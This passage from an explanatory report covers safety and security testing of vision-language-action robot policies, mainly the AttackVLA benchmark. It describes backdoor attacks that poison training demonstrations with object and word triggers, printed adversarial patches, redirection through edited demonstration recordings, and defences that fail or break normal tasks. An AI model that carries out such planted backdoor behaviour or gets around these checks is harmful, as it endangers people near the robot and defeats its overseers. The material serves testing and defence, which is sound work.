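A robot can also look safe because it does nothing. Off-the-shelf VLAs broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, but in many of those they never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues separate the two effects with

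violation rate = share of runs in which the robot touches something relevant × violation rate in those runs.

Fine-tuning π0.5 on safe demonstrations raised how often the robot acted from 41% to 84% and lowered how often it committed a violation when it acted from 54% to 21%, so the overall violation rate fell from about 22% to 18%. For π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because the robot acted much more often, even though it was safer when it did. Attack results can mislead in the same way, since a policy that rarely moves will have a low targeted success rate.

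A robot that stops to ask about every recording would score perfectly on the conflict row but be useless in a kitchen, so the rate of stopping on malicious recordings should be reported alongside the rate on benign ones.

### AttackVLA as a test case

*AttackVLA* is the closest thing to a common test bench for attacks on VLAs. Most earlier attacks had been tested only on OpenVLA in simulation, each with its own set-up. The framework divides the work into building the data, training the model and running it. Both the data and the runs can be simulated or physical. An attacker plants a backdoor through the data but introduces a printed patch only when the robot runs. The benchmark covers six attacks on live inputs and three backdoor methods, using LIBERO with OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast.

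The benchmark measures success differently for each kind of attack. Some attacks succeed if the robot fails its task, while others require the arm to stay still throughout the run. Only BackdoorVLA, the benchmark's own attack, has to make the robot carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker.

To plant that behaviour, the researchers altered 4% of the training demonstrations. They added an object to the scene and a marker word to the instruction, and replaced the recorded actions with the attacker's sequence. In simulation, targeted success averaged 75.4% on OpenVLA, 51.6% on SpatialVLA and 48.2% on π0-fast, for a headline average of 58.4%. Another table in the paper lists 43.2% for π0-fast at the same poisoning rate, which would lower the overall average to 56.7%.

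Targeted success varied widely around this average, with 81.5% on the suite that varies objects but 28.1% on the suite of long tasks. The word alone averaged 66.7%, which was better than both triggers together, and the object alone averaged 46.2%. Huang and colleagues measured at most 15.5% for BackdoorVLA when they poisoned only 1% of the data and tested other models, so a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions behind it.

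The researchers then tried three attacks on a physical Franka arm running π0-fast. TMA is a printed patch, and TabVLA is a backdoor that opens the gripper. For the third attack, BackdoorVLA, they trained one model to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish can when the triggers appeared and another to put it on a plate.

| Attack | What counts as success | π0-fast in simulation | π0-fast on the Franka arm |
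|---|---|---|---|
| TMA | The task fails | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| TabVLA, object as trigger | The arm stays still | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA | The robot completes the attacker's sequence | 48.2% | 50.0% |

Of the three attacks, TabVLA looked the most worrying in simulation but was the weakest on the physical arm. The physical tasks were different from the simulated ones, so this isn't a clean test of the simulator, but it is a reason not to drop an attack from physical testing because it did badly in simulation.

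The physical results also show that a failure rate can be weak evidence of an attack's effect. The BackdoorVLA models failed 40% of their tasks even without the triggers, and TMA's 42.5% failure rate is barely higher. The two figures can't be subtracted because the models were trained differently, so a reader can't tell how much of the 42.5% the patch caused. The paper warns that failures may come from the model's own limitations. BackdoorVLA's 50% is much better evidence because it counts only completed attacks. A measured rate of unwanted activation would settle the question, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

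Tests of defences on OpenVLA show why success on normal tasks has to be reported with every attack success rate. Putting a protective sentence before each instruction reduced BackdoorVLA's success from 75.4% to zero, but it also reduced success on normal tasks to zero. Using a language model to screen the instructions for triggers lowered the attack's success only to 54.7%, and adding noise to the images had no effect.

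None of the three models follows a demonstration prompt, so *AttackVLA* can't show what happens when somebody swaps or edits one. The framework would need another stage for material the policy reads when it runs. Its measure of targeted attacks would also need to change, because BackdoorVLA succeeds only if the robot reproduces the attacker's sequence, while a policy like BPP adapts its movements to the scene. The cup's final position is a better test. For robots that save their own runs, the test should also continue for many tasks after the attack, as it does in MemoryDojo for software agents.

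### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the developer runs the conflict condition 60 times and the cup never ends up on the tray. If the true redirection rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no redirection is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The result rules out only rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who could try 20 times against a robot with a 5% rate would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

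The upper limit after n trials without a redirection is about 3/n. Getting it below 1% takes 299 trials, and below 0.1% takes almost 3,000. A simulator can run that many overnight, much faster than a person who has to reset a table after each trial.

The trials also have to be independent, so testing in new scenes is usually more informative than repeating trials in the same ones. If the 60 runs consist of ten repeats in each of six scenes, and the outcome depends mostly on the scene, the developer learns little more than they would from six trials, for which the upper limit is 39%.

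Matched scenes help test whether an alteration has any effect. Suppose the cup ends up on the tray in nine of 60 scenes with the altered recording and in none with the correct one. If the alteration had no effect, each of those nine differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all nine favouring the attacker would be one in 512. Runs in unrelated scenes would need larger numbers to be as convincing.

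These calculations all assume randomly chosen conditions, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible edits to a recording and ten of them redirect the robot. Sixty random edits would miss all ten about 55% of the time. An attacker with a good simulator could try all 1,000 and then use one that works every time. The confidence limit is therefore valid for the average edit but not for the worst one. For the adaptive condition, it is more useful to report how many runs the attacker's search took, what access the attacker had, and whether the success rate was still rising when the search ended.

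### Five stages before ordinary use

Cheap tests should come first, and each stage needs a condition for stopping that the developer sets before seeing the results.

| Stage | Test | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Give the policy stored observations with each recording and compare the actions it predicts | The cupboard and tray recordings give nearly the same actions, or a harmless edit changes them a lot |
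| Physics simulation | Run all six conditions in many scenes | The upper limit on targeted success exceeds the agreed level, or the adaptive attacker finds an edit that works reliably |
| Learned world model | Run the policy in generated video of the real kitchen, with hazards added | A believable video shows the robot redirected or doing something unsafe |
| Hardware with reduced force and dummy objects | Repeat a matched sample of scenes and every failure found so far | Results are clearly worse than the earlier stages predicted, or the emergency stop fails |
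| Limited trial | Let a few trained users do approved tasks, with a person at the stop button | The robot pursues a wrong goal and nobody can explain why |

Testing on recorded data can quickly reveal a policy that ignores its prompt. But the stored images don't change in response to the robot's actions, so these tests can't show whether an error grows or corrects itself. Ye and colleagues found image patterns that closely matched the attacker's recorded actions but still failed once the robot moved. The reverse could also happen if a small early error led the robot to a different task.

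Physics simulators now predict the relative performance of policies quite well. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated results for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results on 752 real tasks. For opening and closing objects, the correlation was positive but much less certain. *X2Real* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.96 for success on general manipulation, but putting glasses on a wooden shelf succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. If that had been the attacker's goal, the simulator would have shown no redirections, although the physical robot could do the task.

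A simulator's success rates can correlate highly with real ones without matching them. A simulator that always gave half the true rate would have a perfect correlation of 1. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that developers have to check a simulator with paired simulated and real measurements, since realistic images are little evidence that it is accurate. It also describes mean maximum rank violation, a measure of how badly a simulator misorders policies. For each policy, developers find the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these gaps across policies. The best score is 0. If two policies succeed 80% and 70% of the time in reality but the simulator ranks the weaker one first, the score is 0.10.

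Safety is harder to predict from simulation than task success. Peng and colleagues compared three policies in four matched settings, running each policy 30 times per setting in simulation and 30 times on a physical arm. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in both, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but their frequency in simulation did not predict their frequency on the arm. The physical scenes were only approximate copies, and a person scored them instead of the automatic monitor, which may explain some of the gap. Nobody has made this kind of comparison for redirection, so a developer shouldn't assume that it will transfer as well as task success does.

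The developer can correct a simulated rate with a smaller number of real runs. SureSim, a method covered by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, uses paired trials to put a confidence interval on real performance. The basic idea is

estimated real rate = simulated rate over all scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes.

If the simulator shows redirection in 3% of 2,000 scenes, and 100 of those scenes are also run on the robot, with redirection in 2% of them in simulation and 5% on the robot, the estimate for the robot is the simulator's 3% plus the 3-point difference, or 6%. When the simulator and the robot hardly agree from scene to scene, most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 real runs, and the other 1,900 simulated runs do little to reduce it.

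### Learned world models and automatic judges

A learned world model can start from a photograph of the actual kitchen and generate video of a robot following the policy there, so nobody has to build each object in a simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compared such videos with more than 1,600 real trials. The videos could be used to rank eight versions of a policy accurately, but the policies succeeded less often in the videos than in the real trials. A redirected robot also has to complete a task, so the videos might also underestimate how often redirection works.

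The DeepMind team also used the system to look for dangerous behaviour. They edited hazards into the starting image and ran the policy in the resulting video. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team then reproduced both behaviours on the physical robot with props. In another test, the policy was told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana instead. The matched-demonstration test should count this kind of mistake separately from a dropped object, even though no attacker was involved here.

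Each video lasted eight seconds, so it could miss failures later in a longer task. The videos did not reliably simulate contact with small objects, and sometimes an object appeared from nowhere. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the world model. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe, but a believable failure is a good reason to stop and investigate.

Other world models give similar rankings with little compute. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies in 100 hours on one type of Nvidia processor, and the match improved as the number of trials grew. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) started its simulated and physical runs from the same 20 arrangements per task, as a matched test requires.

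Testing also requires a way to decide whether each run succeeded. Li and colleagues report that on FailBench, the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 77% of redirected runs and 77% of the others, and 50 runs in 1,000 are redirected. It would catch about 38 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 218 of the other 950. For video and physical runs, people should therefore check at least the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. In a physics simulator, the program can read the cup's position directly.

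### Hardware and the first users

On hardware, the kitchen robot would start with a plastic cup, an empty bin and a foam knife, at reduced force and speed. Dummy objects are sensible even when no attack is planned, because the robots in *RedVLA* picked up a real knife after an ordinary instruction. But the dummies have to look and behave enough like the originals, because a policy that has never seen a foam knife may ignore it, and a light plastic cup won't reveal a weak grip. Lower speed also changes the sequence of images the robot receives, so the developer should raise the speed in steps and repeat part of the test at each step.

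The limited trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as relatives reusing each other's recordings or a label that means different things to two people. It can't establish that the attack rate is low, because few users will be attacked and those who are may not notice. The logs should include the recording, the instruction and the final position of each object, so that someone can later reconstruct how a wrong outcome happened.

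### What standards and the law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity provisions, limited to threats that can affect safety. The standard doesn't cover consumer robots in private homes, so it wouldn't apply to the kitchen robot.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, according to Nemko's *New EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2025). Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting its safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of interference with its software or configuration.

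How this applies to a demonstration prompt is less clear. A recording is data, so the duty to protect data applies if the recording is critical for safety. The duty to collect evidence mentions software and configuration but not data in general, so a manufacturer might argue that a swapped video needs no log entry. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a recording that makes the robot hand someone a knife blade first could clearly create one, but a recording that makes it put a cup in the bin probably doesn't.

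For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the control system must not allow actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". That could limit redirection, but how much depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines the task. If the task is "tidying the kitchen", a demonstration could redirect the robot from putting items in the cupboard to putting them in the bin, and both actions would be within the task. It is also debatable whether a policy counts as self-evolving when its weights stay fixed and only its recorded demonstrations change.

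Manufacturers can use a new standard, EN 50742, to meet the regulation's requirements on corruption and control systems. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says the standard aims to protect control functions, especially safety functions, from unauthorised interference, rather than to define general IT security. The regulation's safety requirements don't specify an acceptable redirection rate or a number of trials. The developer has to choose both and decide which recordings are critical.

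The EU's AI Act goes further in that its rules for high-risk systems explicitly mention data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. But those rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, explains that it moves machinery to a sector-based approach, which removes the direct application of the Act's technical obligations. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) point out that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. They note that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but object that a standard can't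 create protections the law doesn't guarantee.
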